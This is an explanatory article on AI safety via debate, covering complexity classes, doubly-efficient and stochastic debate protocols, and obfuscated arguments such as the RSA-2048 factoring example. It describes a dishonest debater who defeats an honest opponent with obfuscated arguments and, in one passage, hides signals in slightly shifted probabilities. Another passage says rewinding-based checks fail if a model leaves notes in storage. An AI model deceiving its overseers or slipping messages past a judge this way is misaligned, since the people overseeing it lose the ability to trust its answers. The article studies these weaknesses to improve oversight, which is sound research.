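# Which questions debate can settle when the debaters have limited computing power

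## Debate, and what its guarantee requires of the honest side

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI systems, called debaters, argue for opposite answers, and a judge picks the winner. The judge is usually a person and knows less than either debater. Training rewards the winner, in the hope that true answers win more often than false ones. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Computer scientists at Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and several universities have since worked out much of its theory.

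Debate is meant to address a limit of training models on human ratings, which works as long as the raters can recognise a good output. When a flaw is too subtle for them to notice, training rewards answers that merely look right. A second AI system could point out the flaw, and if its criticism is misleading, the first system could expose that.

In the basic game, two debaters, Alice and Bob, see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum. Irving and his co-authors illustrate it with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one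 side can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind.

The possible statements about Alaska and Bali, the replies to them, and the replies to those replies form an enormous tree. A debate follows a single path down this tree, so the debaters don't list all the merits of either place. If both sides always choose their best statement, the end of that path shows who would win in the tree as a whole. Similarly, an amateur watching two professionals play Go can't evaluate the moves but can count the final score.

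During training, the debaters play many such games, typically as two copies of one model, and the verdicts serve as the reward. After training, a user can take the model's opening answer without running a debate, so the quality of that answer depends on which answers the game rewarded. Irving and colleagues base the method on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they treat whether this holds in a given setting as an empirical question. Their first test used pictures of handwritten digits. A judge program that saw six randomly chosen pixels named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When two debaters, one honest and one committed in advance to a false digit, took turns choosing the pixels, the judge chose the true digit for 88.9% of the pictures. The debaters played close to perfectly because the game was small enough for them to explore thousands of continuations before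 each move, which is possible for few questions of practical interest.

### Completeness and soundness

A debate protocol specifies what each debater may say, which parts of the exchange the judge reads, and how the verdict is decided. Its designers want it to be complete and sound. Completeness means that a debater who states the true answer and argues it properly wins. Soundness means that a debater who states a false answer loses, whatever arguments it uses.

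Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, define completeness and soundness using probabilities. Suppose Alice argues for "yes" and Bob for "no". The protocol has completeness *c* if, whenever the true answer is yes and Alice follows the prescribed strategy, the judge decides for yes with probability at least *c*, whatever Bob does. It has soundness *s* if, whenever the true answer is no and Bob follows the prescribed strategy, the judge decides for yes with probability at most *s*, whatever Alice does. The definition requires *c* to be above one half and *s* below it, so a protocol with both properties guarantees that the judge is more likely to be right than wrong when the debater on the correct side follows the prescribed strategy. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict then makes errors as rare as one likes.

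A judge who always decides for yes gives a protocol perfect completeness and no soundness, and a judge who always decides for no does the reverse. Serious protocols can also fail in either way. In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano described long arguments in which neither debater can find a mistake, although some of the arguments contain one. A judge who accepts every such argument will accept some false conclusions, which weakens soundness. A judge who rejects them all will reject some true conclusions too, which weakens completeness.

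*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) deliberately gives up some completeness to keep soundness. Its protocol is sound, on average over the questions, for any argument the dishonest side constructs. It is complete only if the honest side can find an argument whose conclusion survives small changes in the probabilities of its parts, so a correct but fragile argument loses. This failure is milder in training than a lack of soundness, because the system earns no reward for a true answer it can defend only with a fragile argument, whereas an unsound protocol rewards false answers.

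### Sorting questions by difficulty

Theorists describe which questions a protocol can settle using computational complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. A problem here is a whole family of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is this number prime?" asked of every number, because a machine could answer any single question by storing its answer. Theorists represent the family by the set of inputs for which the answer is yes, and they call this set a language. In this example, the language is the set of prime numbers.

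The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains that a method's efficiency depends on how fast the number of steps grows with the length of the input. If the input has *n* digits, a method that takes *n*² or *n*³ steps remains usable for long inputs, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps soon becomes impractical. The class **P**, for polynomial time, contains the problems that some method can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. One such problem is deciding whether two numbers share a factor larger than 1, which Euclid's algorithm does with at most about five divisions per decimal digit.

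**NP** contains the problems in which every "yes" answer has a certificate, a piece of evidence that anyone can check in polynomial time. One example is the problem of deciding whether some way of setting a logical formula's variables to true or false makes the whole formula true. Finding such a setting may require searching through exponentially many, but checking a proposed one takes a single pass through the formula. **coNP** contains the problems in which every "no" answer has a certificate. One example is deciding whether a formula is true under every setting, because a single setting that makes it false proves that the answer is no.

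**MA**, short for Merlin–Arthur, is NP with a checker that may toss coins and may err with small probability. One example is the question of whether small whole numbers can fill the blanks in two long algebraic expressions so that the expressions agree for all values of their variables. The numbers are the certificate. Multiplying out the expressions could take exponentially long, so the checker tries random values of the variables, which almost always expose a difference if there is one.

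**PSPACE** contains the problems that a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it runs for exponentially many steps. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. This problem is in PSPACE because a machine can try every line of play and reuse the same memory for each. PSPACE includes all four of the other classes.

### Human judgement as an oracle

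None of these classes involves people, yet debate is meant for questions that depend on human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) therefore add an oracle, a black box that takes a question, written as a string of bits, and returns yes or no in a single step. Instructions in ordinary language serve as the computer program, which consults the oracle wherever it needs a person's opinion, for instance on whether a clause in a contract means what its drafter intended. Nobody can look inside the box or reason about how it reaches its answers. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, describe this as the common assumption of theoretical work on debate. With a black box, the classical theorems that let a single untrusted machine convince a weak verifier fail, so the verifier has to rely on competition between two debaters instead.

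The debaters and the judge may all query the oracle, but only the judge's queries take human time, because a person has to answer them. When a debater queries it, the model predicts what a person would say, based on its training. Brown-Cohen and Irving explain in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* why human answers are scarce, using the case of Robert Moses, an unelected New York official who drafted state laws. A few phrases in those laws gave Moses great power, and the legislators who sponsored and passed them did not notice. To rule out such phrases in a language model's draft, expert lawyers would have to read all of it, and that effort would yield the reward for only one training example. A useful protocol must therefore work with only a few queries from the judge, however long the draft is.

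### Why perfect debaters reach PSPACE

The 2018 paper replaces the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm *H*, allows the debaters unlimited computing power, and uses no oracle. Irving and colleagues prove that for every problem in PSPACE there is a judge *H* for which debate with optimal play gives the right answer in a polynomial number of steps.

The proof builds up one statement at a time. With no debaters, *H* answers the question *q* alone and can handle the problems in P. If Alice may make one statement *x*, the answer is yes when there is an *x* such that *H* accepts *q* together with *x*. That is the definition of NP, with *x* as the certificate. If Bob may reply, the answer is yes when there is an *x* such that for every reply *y*, *H* still accepts. Each further statement adds another layer, and a whole debate corresponds to the formula

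∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …)

where ∃ stands for "there is a move such that" and ∀ for "for every reply". A textbook theorem holds that every problem in PSPACE can take this form, with a polynomial number of layers and a polynomial-time *H* at the end.

If the formula is true, Alice has an opening move that leaves the rest true whatever Bob replies, then another such move, and so on until *H* accepts. If the formula is false, Bob can answer each of Alice's moves with one that keeps it false, and *H* rejects. Perfect play by the honest side therefore gives completeness and soundness without error. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, reports an extension to the larger class NEXP, whose certificates may be exponentially long. It uses cross-examination, in which a debater questions earlier copies of its opponent that do not know how the debate has gone since and so cannot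 adjust their answers to fit.

The judge has to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) counted how many bits of the input and the debate a judge must read. They proved that for every problem debate can settle when the debaters have unlimited computing power, this number need grow only with the logarithm of the input's length. If a circuit of about a million logic gates can compute the answer, 23 bits are enough. The unrealistic part of the 2018 theorem is what it assumes about the debaters.

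### The step that needs unlimited computing power

Barnes and colleagues give a miniature debate in which the dishonest side claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The claim splits into two subclaims, one for each half of the range, and at least one must be wrong because the total is wrong. The dishonest side claims five primes up to 10. The honest side knows that there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7) and challenges that half. To support its count of five, the dishonest side then claims two primes between 5 and 10, where the only one is 7. A couple more splits would reduce the dispute to a single number, such as 9, which the judge can test without help.

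Irving and colleagues use the same protocol to count all the primes below 2ⁿ. For *n* = 200, the debate needs only about 200 rounds, and the judge only has to add pairs of numbers and test whether one number is prime at the end. But in each round, Bob must point out which half of the range has the false count. To know this in the first round, he must know how many primes there are in one of the halves. The best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite for this takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, which is about 10³⁰ here. A machine performing a billion billion steps per second would need about 40,000 years. A dishonest Alice only has to invent a plausible count for one half and subtract it from the false total to get the other.

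The honest side faces the same demand in every debate of this form. When a false claim is split into subclaims, at least one of them must be false, and the proof assumes that the honest side knows which. An honest Alice must likewise find the true count for each half. In the formula, "there is a move" means only that a winning move exists, and a debater with unlimited computing power can always find it. A bounded debater, which can do only a feasible amount of computation, may be certain that its opponent's argument contains an error but be unable to locate it. Researchers call such an argument obfuscated.

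Irving and colleagues offered the complexity classes as analogies and did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), Evan Hubinger made the condition explicit. He said that a training method reaches a class if we could trust the model's answers to problems in that class once we knew the model was optimal. A commenter objected that physical machines cannot solve problems outside P. If PSPACE is larger than P, as most complexity theorists believe, nobody can build the optimal debaters, and the theorem does not establish that the debaters people can build are safe. Another commenter replied that it is still useful to know what happens at the optimum, much as a proof that a learning algorithm would eventually converge gives some reason to trust it. That is a fair defence of studying ideal play, but it gives little reason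 to trust recursive debates, because a nearly optimal debater can lose the whole debate by once challenging a true subclaim instead of the false one.

Barnes and Christiano had hoped that trained models would have internal shortcuts for finding the false subclaim, even in arguments far too large to write out, but after their experiments with human debaters they judged this too optimistic. They concluded that if debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA, roughly those that someone with a debater's resources could verify from a certificate. They too meant this as an analogy, and such an upper limit does not determine which problems within it a given protocol can handle. That depends on how a question breaks into subclaims, and on whether the honest side can find the false one with about as much computation as its opponent spent on the argument.

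## A literature review carried out step by step: answers with a full written argument

An honest debater can find the false step in an argument if its opponent has written out every step and there are few enough of them to redo. Brown-Cohen and colleagues built their 2023 protocol, doubly-efficient debate, on this observation. Their running example is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies to test whether caffeine improves learning in college students. A researcher gives an AI system a plan in ordinary language. The system must search the literature, discard studies with clear methodological flaws, and keep only randomised controlled trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks. It then pools the results with a standard statistical model and looks for why the studies differ.

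Many of these steps are mechanical, but deciding whether a flaw is clear takes judgement, so the plan uses the human-judgement oracle for that step. An AI system can predict how an expert would answer for each study, but the researcher has no reason to trust those predictions without checking them. If the search finds 2,000 studies, checking takes 2,000 expert opinions. The protocol is called "doubly-efficient" because honest debaters need only polynomial time, and the judge needs far less time than they do and very few human answers.

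### One disputed step

Alice carries out the plan and writes down the full transcript, with a predicted human answer wherever the plan calls for one. Bob then points to a single step he considers wrong. The judge checks whether that step follows from the earlier entries it depends on. If the step is a human judgement, the judge asks a person that one question. Alice wins if the step is correct, and otherwise Bob wins.

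Suppose for now that people always give the same answer to the same question. If the plan leads to "yes" and Alice has followed it, every step in her transcript is correct, so Bob loses whichever step he points to. If the plan leads to "no" and Alice claims "yes", her transcript must contain a wrong step, because correct steps would have led her to "no". Bob finds it by carrying out the plan himself and looking for the first entry where his transcript differs from hers. Alice's entry there does not follow from the earlier entries, which are the same in both transcripts. For example, she may have written that an expert would find no clear flaw in a trial that lost half its participants. Bob points to that entry, a person looks at the trial, and Alice loses.

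Extra computing power does not help a dishonest Alice, because Bob recomputes each entry in her transcript, however plausible it looks. Recomputing a transcript with *T* entries takes him about *T* steps, no matter how long Alice spent composing it. The theorem therefore holds even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. If each question to a person is at most *l* symbols long, an honest debater needs O(*T* log *T*) steps, meaning at most some fixed multiple of *T* log *T*. The judge needs O(*l* log *T*) steps and O(1) human answers, a number that does not grow with the length of the review. The logarithms appear because it takes about log *T* bits to give the position of one entry among *T*.

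In another version of the protocol, Alice states what the computation's memory contained at the halfway point instead of handing over the transcript. Bob says which half of the run contains the error, and they repeat this on the chosen half until a single step remains. A run of a million steps takes 20 rounds. Unlike the honest side in the debate about counting primes, Bob can feasibly find out which half is wrong, by running the plan, which has only *T* steps.

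In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' proposal, people answer questions only during training. In deployment, the debate continues without them, and users trust Alice's output as long as Bob raises no objection.

### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply the same idea to the judge's reading. A problem's debate query complexity is the smallest number of bits that a judge must read to reach the right verdict. Suppose a circuit of *s* two-input logic gates computes the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob gives the number of one gate whose output does not fit its inputs. The judge reads the log₂ *s* bits of Bob's number and three more bits for that gate's inputs and output, which gives the 23 bits for a million gates.

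This method can reduce how much the judge reads in any debate with a polynomial-time judge. Alice and Bob first hold the debate as usual. Alice then writes out, gate by gate, how the original judge would evaluate it, and Bob disputes one gate. The number of bits the judge reads therefore need only grow with the logarithm of the input's length *n*. This is close to the minimum. If the answer depends on all *n* input bits, the judge must be able to reach each of them. A judge who reads *k* bits, choosing each based on those already read, can reach fewer than 2ᵏ places, so the judge needs more than log₂ *n* bits. Letting the judge toss coins and err up to one third of the time lowers this limit by at most three bits.

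Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a million-bit input, which they say needs around 20 queries regardless of the problem's complexity. Strictly, 20 is the lower limit. If evaluating the debate takes a circuit of *n*² gates, their construction needs 43 queries, which is still very few.

All these results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. The assumption is harmless for problems in P, because an honest debater in the gate-by-gate debate only has to evaluate the circuit. It matters for the harder problems in PSPACE, because the shortened debate still contains the original one and is therefore no more feasible. It remains an open problem how many bits the judge would need if the debaters had limited computing power, and what effect allowing questions to a human oracle would have.

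### When Alice has to supply the plan

A researcher might ask only whether caffeine helps and leave the plan to the AI system. Alice then first gives a plan and a justification for each part, which together serve as the certificate. The debate then covers a longer computation that checks that every part of the plan and its justification is clearly correct, and then executes the plan. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that their guarantees also hold for problems in NP and, under a condition on uncertain judgements, for problems in MA. In both cases, the checking may include questions to the human oracle.

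The computing requirements in these theorems cover only the work that remains once Alice has the certificate. Finding a good plan may be the hardest part of the task, and the theorems don't help an honest Alice who knows that a certificate exists but cannot find it. Bob's job is easier because, when the true answer is "no", every certificate Alice could offer fails the check, and he only has to find the failing step in the one she chose.

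This version also gives Alice freedom that a researcher may not want her to have. The debate settles whether *some* plan passes inspection and yields "yes". Suppose experts would accept a minimum trial length of either six or eight weeks, and the two choices lead to different conclusions. Alice can try both in private and present the one that supports her answer. Li and colleagues mention that a research task implicitly forbids a similar practice, computing hundreds of statistics and then analysing the most surprising one. Bob can object to Alice's selection only if the inspection covers how she arrived at her plan.

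### When experts disagree about a study

Experts do not always agree on whether a flaw is clear. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model this by having the oracle answer "yes" to each question with some probability, independently each time someone asks it. With real human answers, the plan must still say "yes" with probability above two thirds when that is the true answer, and below one third when it is not.

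In this version, Alice states at every step the probability that the next entry is "yes", and the debaters draw the entry at random with that probability. If Alice controlled the draw, she could choose the convenient answer every time and claim it was chance. Each debater therefore asks a fresh copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1, and they add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part. The result is uniformly random as long as at least one of the two numbers is. For example, if the numbers are 0.7 and 0.6, the result is 0.3. If Alice stated a probability of 0.75, the entry is "yes" because 0.3 is below 0.75.

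Bob can stop the debate at any step by disputing the stated probability, and the judge then asks many people the question. Suppose Alice leaves a study out and says that three quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in it. If the share who find one is close enough to three quarters, Alice wins, and otherwise Bob wins. If Bob never objects, the last entry is the verdict.

The fresh copies must have no information about what happens elsewhere in the debate. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to ensure this. Whoever runs the model saves its state and later restores it, so its answer cannot depend on anything that happened after the save. The method fails if the model can leave notes in storage that the restoration does not reset.

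Small errors in the stated probabilities are unavoidable, and over *T* steps, errors of about 1/*T* each can add up to a different verdict. The theorem therefore applies only to plans that are *K*-Lipschitz, which means that their conclusions do not react too strongly to small changes in human opinion. Let *O* be the real oracle and *O*′ any other oracle, and let δ be the largest difference between their probabilities of "yes" on any single question. The plan is *K*-Lipschitz at *O* if, for every *O*′ and every input,

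|P(plan says yes with *O*) − P(plan says yes with *O*′)| < *K* · δ

Suppose a plan says "yes" only if 100 separate judgements all come out "yes", and people are certain to say "yes" each time. Lowering every probability from 1 to 0.99 lowers the chance of an overall "yes" from 1 to 0.37, so *K* must be more than 63, and even smaller changes raise this minimum to 100. If a plan instead goes by the majority of 101 judgements, each of which comes out "yes" with probability 0.9, lowering these probabilities by 0.01 makes practically no difference, and *K* is only about 2.

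For a *K*-Lipschitz plan, an honest Alice wins with probability at least 3/5, and a dishonest Alice wins with probability at most 2/5 against an honest Bob. Repeating the debate about 130 times and taking the majority verdict raises reliability to 99%. A single debate requires the following resources.

| Human answers | Form of the debate | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Questions to people |
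|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | Halving, with memory of size *S* | O(*T* log *T*) | O(*S* log *T*) | O(1) |
| Always the same | Full transcript | O(*T* log *T*) | O(*l* log *T*) | O(1) |
| Random | Stated probabilities | O(*K*²*T* log *T*) | O(*K*² + *l* log *T*) | O(*K*²) |

The *K*² arises as it would in an opinion poll, where estimating a probability to within ε takes about 1/ε² answers. Here ε must be a small fraction of 1/*K*. Debate therefore saves human effort only if *K* grows more slowly than √*T*. For the plan with 100 judgements that must all hold, *K*² is 10,000, so one dispute would take far more human answers than asking about each judgement directly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' slides for the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning omit the condition on *K* from their informal theorem, which states that debate needs only a constant number of human answers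 for any probabilistic algorithm.

The constant can also be very large. In the published protocol, the judge draws 192*d*² log 100 answers, where *d* is 150*K*. Even for *K* = 1, settling one dispute takes about 20 million human answers. A tighter analysis would reduce this number, and the version of the proof that the team checked by computer uses different constants. As it stands, the theorem shows how the number of answers grows, but nobody could run an experiment that needs this many.

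The judge's tolerance for small errors also lets Alice send hidden signals. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that she can shift all her probabilities slightly up or down to convey something nobody asked about. In their example, a debater arguing that a bridge is unsafe tilts the evidence to suggest neglected maintenance. Shifts below 1/(16*d*) change her chance of winning by little more than one percentage point. The leaked information grows with the number of steps and with the square of the shift. For *K* = 1, the shift must stay below 1/2400, so a noticeable leak would take roughly a million steps if the probabilities are near one half. Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob also challenge a steady drift over many recent steps. This exposes smaller shifts but gives the judge more work.

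### What the theorems assume about people and training

These theorems define the true answer as the one the plan would give with unlimited human judgement. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) contrasts this with a setting where the person doing the checks may get them wrong. Random disagreement among raters does not harm the stochastic protocol, but errors that most people share do. If four in five raters overlook a certain statistical flaw, an honest Alice must report that only a fifth of them would see it, and the flawed study will usually stay in the review. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic errors as an open problem. They also ask whether approximate predictions of human answers would be enough for the debaters, since the theorems assume very accurate ones.

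Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate works only if the two models have equal abilities and one of them is truthful. The objection about equal abilities is weak here, because a debater that can carry out the honest strategy beats even an opponent with unlimited computing power. They are right about truthfulness, since the theorems imply nothing about the verdict if neither debater follows the honest strategy. But training that rewards winning should favour that strategy, because it gives the debater on the true side at least a 3/5 chance of winning.

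Whether training finds that strategy is a separate question. Earlier theory mostly analyses debaters who already know how the judge decides. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) makes this observation and studies debaters who must learn how the judge decides from the verdicts, one question at a time. It constructs some problems for which competing debaters never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

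Wrong verdicts can also do more damage than wrong labels do in ordinary online learning, where the learner's error rate eventually falls to the rate of wrong labels. Lechner and colleagues describe debate problems in which the best learner makes *d* mistakes if every verdict is right, but a number proportional to *d* × *k* if *k* verdicts are wrong. These are worst cases, and a language model begins training with a good deal of knowledge about human judgement. Still, a winning strategy is of little use if training does not find it, and the theorems on doubly-efficient debate do not address whether it will.

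### Why bounded debaters cannot get beyond MA

With a certificate, doubly-efficient debate can settle problems in MA. Barnes and Christiano concluded that bounded debaters cannot settle problems outside MA, and a short argument shows why. In any such debate, the honest Alice and the honest Bob are both polynomial-time programs, though Alice may work from a certificate. Someone with polynomial time could therefore ask for the certificate and run Alice's, Bob's and the judge's programs on one computer, without the debaters.

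If the true answer is "yes", the right certificate makes the simulated judge answer "yes", because the debate is complete. If the true answer is "no", the simulated Alice is a dishonest debater whatever the certificate, and Bob beats her because the debate is sound. The simulation is thus a randomized polynomial-time check of a certificate, and the check may err, which is the definition of MA. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) use part of this argument in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, where they let the judge run Bob's program to show that a limit on proofs by a single AI system also applies to debate.

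Debate between bounded debaters therefore establishes no answers that polynomial-time checking could not, but it does save human effort. The simulation would need a human answer at every point where the plan calls for one, which happens 2,000 times in the caffeine review. With two real debaters, the judge needs very few. Chiesa and colleagues likewise note that a second debater makes it possible to check answers with little work when a single debater cannot.

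A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post asked why the debaters could not write out their full arguments at the start and then quote the weak passages in each other's text. The reply was that this works, and is close to how debate would probably run in practice, but only for arguments short enough to write down. A debater in P can write only polynomially many steps, and the resulting text is a certificate that can be checked in polynomial time, so the method can settle only questions in MA.

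For arguments of that length, Barnes and Christiano suggest an even simpler method, in which a model trained to imitate a human checker checks every step. But the researcher then has to trust the model's predictions, which was the original problem. In a debate, Bob gains by exposing a wrong prediction, and a person settles the dispute.

Requiring a full written argument excludes many answers. Barnes and Christiano think experts can be justifiably 90% confident in many more answers than they could defend in reasonable time with an explicit argument that a layperson can check. The same may be true of AI systems that rely on learned shortcuts.

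### When the readable argument is too long to write

In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen and Irving respond to the objection that some of an AI system's reasoning may not break down into steps that people can judge. They argue that human judgement and the AI system's processing are both computations, and that, according to a widely held thesis, one kind of computer can imitate another with at most a polynomial slowdown. The human-readable version of an argument should therefore be at most polynomially longer than the AI system's own version. They concede that this may still be far too long.

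Suppose that an AI system reaches its answer in 10,000 steps, and that each step takes another 10,000 to spell out for a human reader. The readable argument then has 10,000 squared, or 100 million, steps. At 100 steps per second, the system needs 100 seconds for the answer and eleven and a half days for the readable argument, and Bob needs about as long to redo that argument. If the system takes a million steps, each of which expands into a million readable ones, the answer takes under three hours and the argument about 317 years. The judge's work hardly changes, since Bob's pointer to the disputed step grows only from 27 bits to 40 and a person still answers one question.

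One way to shorten the debate is to expand only the disputed step. Alice writes her million steps in her own terms, and Bob picks one. Alice expands it into a million readable steps, and Bob picks one of those for the judge. The debate then takes two million steps instead of a trillion. This works if Bob can tell which of Alice's original steps is false as easily as she wrote them. Brown-Cohen and Irving point out that it fails if Alice's argument is obfuscated, because Bob then has to expand every step to find the error, which takes a trillion steps again.

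## Is RSA-2048 composite? Claims that something exists and claims that nothing does

A dishonest debater can build an obfuscated argument even about a question that a laptop answers in a fraction of a second. The standard example asks whether a large number is composite, which means that it has a factor other than 1 and itself. ("Factor" below always means a factor of this kind.)

One can prove that a number is composite without finding any of its factors. Fermat's little theorem states that if *N* is prime and *a* is not a multiple of *N*, dividing *a*ᴺ⁻¹ by *N* leaves a remainder of 1. Take *N* = 91 and *a* = 2. Since 2¹² is 4,096, or 45 × 91 + 1, it leaves a remainder of 1, and so does its seventh power, 2⁸⁴. Multiplying by 2⁶ shows that 2⁹⁰ leaves a remainder of 64. If 91 were prime, the remainder would be 1, so 91 is composite, though the calculation does not reveal the factors 7 and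 13. A remainder of 1 would not have proved that 91 is prime, since 3⁹⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 91.

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit (2,048-bit) number that RSA Security published as a challenge. It is the product of two large primes, which the company kept secret. RSA encryption relies on such products being hard to factor. Fermat's test on RSA-2048 takes about 2,048 squarings, with a division by RSA-2048 after each to keep the numbers short. An honest debater could therefore defend the answer "composite" with the protocol from the literature review. The transcript would consist of a short proof of Fermat's theorem and a few thousand multiplications, and the opponent would have to point to a wrong step.

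### The liar's argument

The difficulty arises when the dishonest side can choose the argument. Barnes and Christiano imagine a debater who claims that RSA-2048 has no factors and supports this with two subclaims, that no factor lies below some number *X* and that none lies above it. The debater picks *X* so that, as far as anyone can tell, a factor is equally likely to lie on either side. Only numbers up to the square root of RSA-2048 need checking, because the smaller of its two prime factors must be in that range, but that still leaves about 1.6 × 10³⁰⁸ candidates.

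The inference is valid, since a number with no factor in either range is prime. But both debaters know from Fermat's test that RSA-2048 is composite, so they know one of the two subclaims is false. To win, the honest debater has to say which one. The dishonest debater then splits that range in two and makes the same pair of claims about the halves. After about 1,024 rounds a single candidate remains, and the judge can test it with one division.

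A program that always named the false half would eventually find the prime factor. An efficient honest strategy for this debate would therefore be an efficient method of factoring, and nobody knows of one for ordinary computers. The liar, by contrast, only has to write down the boundaries of the ranges.

If the honest side guesses, its chance of having been right every time halves with each round. That chance is about one in a million after 20 rounds, and about one in 10³⁰⁸ by the time the judge can check anything. Splitting the range into more parts each round doesn't improve the odds. In Brown-Cohen and Irving's version, from *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the liar divides all the numbers up to *N* into many intervals, at most two of which contain a factor. With a million intervals per round, the debate ends in about 52 rounds instead of 1,024, but each guess is almost certain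 to be wrong.

### Whether factoring is still hard

The example assumes that factoring is infeasible, which nobody has proved. As of 1 December 2026, the tracking site *Is RSA broken?* listed RSA-2048 as unfactored. The longest challenge number with known factors has 896 bits. Weis (2026) published its two primes in *RSA-896* after factoring it with Anthropic's model Claude on 19 September. The tracking site estimates that the work would take about 30 years on a single graphics processor, and extrapolates that RSA-2048 would take 35 billion times as long, or about a trillion years. The extrapolation is rough and applies only to the best method now public.

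A better method could exist. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI reported in a joint statement on 5 December that unreleased models at both companies had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not name any algorithm. According to bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the findings did not break RSA-2048. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (Gidney, 2025) estimates that a quantum computer with fewer than a million noisy qubits could factor a number of this size in less than a week, but the largest number that the tracking site lists as factored by quantum hardware is 21.

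If someone found a fast way to factor, the honest debater could identify the false interval, and this argument would stop working. A liar would then need another search problem that is hard for both debaters.

### Why the honest side cannot just say that something is wrong

The honest side can truthfully tell the judge that one of the liar's two subclaims must be false, but the liar can make the same reply. In Barnes and Christiano's version, the honest side supports "composite" with a primality test and a two-step proof that the test works. The first step is that a certain lemma is true, and the second is that the lemma implies the test never wrongly labels a number composite. The liar answers that one of these steps must be wrong but can't say which. Each side now insists that the other's argument contains an error somewhere. Every step of the honest argument is correct, and almost every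 step of the dishonest one is too, so a spot check can't tell them apart.

Letting the debaters state probabilities helps less than one might expect. In an example from Barnes and Christiano, a claim has a 98% chance of being true and the liar says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whichever number is closer to the outcome, the liar wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore adopted a scoring rule under which honest probabilities earn the most on average. In the factoring debate, though, the honest side gives each candidate a chance of around one in 10³⁰⁸ of being a factor, and the liar gives it zero. The honest side scores better on average only because of debates in which the candidate is a factor, and those will never take place.

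Their rules also let a debater answer each subclaim on the assumption that the opponent's earlier ones are true. The honest side can then say that if there is no factor below *X*, there is one above it. This is correct, but it gives the judge nothing to check. Repeating the step eventually leads to the claim that if none of the other candidates is a factor, the last one is. The judge divides by the last candidate and learns only that it is not a factor.

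### Obfuscation without factoring

An example from formal logic by Barnes and Christiano shows how little a liar needs to build an obfuscated argument. Say the liar wants to defend "91 is prime". The liar picks a statement *A* that is as likely to be true as false and that neither side can settle, such as "the smaller prime factor of RSA-2048 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4". The argument then has two subclaims:

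1. *A* is true.
2. If *A* is true, 91 is prime.

Together, the two subclaims imply that 91 is prime. If *A* is true, the second subclaim is false. If *A* is false, the first subclaim is false and the second is true, because in formal logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true. Either way, exactly one subclaim is false, and finding out which one requires determining whether *A* is true.

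The liar can split each subclaim again. To defend *A*, the liar takes another unsettled statement *B* and claims both "if *B*, then *A*" and "if (if *B*, then *A*), then *A*". Both are true if *A* is true. If *A* is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on *B*. The liar defends the other subclaim from the first split in the same way, using a third statement, *C*. There are now four subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and each has a one in four chance of being the false one. Ten levels of splitting give 1,024 subclaims, only one of them false, and 20 levels give about a million.

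A human judge is unlikely to accept that the factors of RSA-2048 have anything to do with whether 91 is prime. Barnes and Christiano therefore describe a recipe for more natural arguments. The debater looks for a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim must also be substantial enough to support the answer and sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater asserts it, argues that the answer follows, and then defends the subclaim the same way. After many repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to support almost anything. The debater never needs to know whether the original answer is right. Barnes and Christiano saw arguments like this when people debated physics problems.

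### Would a judge fall for it?

Barnes and Christiano do not believe that the factoring argument would cause trouble in a real debate. The two sides' arguments look very different, and a judge could learn to distrust the liar's. The honest side could explain that checking a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring. If nobody finds a mistake in the proof, that is good evidence that it has none, but the failure to find a factor is no evidence that RSA-2048 is prime. A reader of their post asked why the judge could not check every step of the honest argument. The judge could do that when the question is whether RSA-2048 is composite.

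They expect other obfuscated arguments to be harder to recognise, because honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. They point out that mathematicians have believed incorrect proofs for years. For instance, Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem was accepted from 1879 until Percy Heawood found the flaw in 1890.

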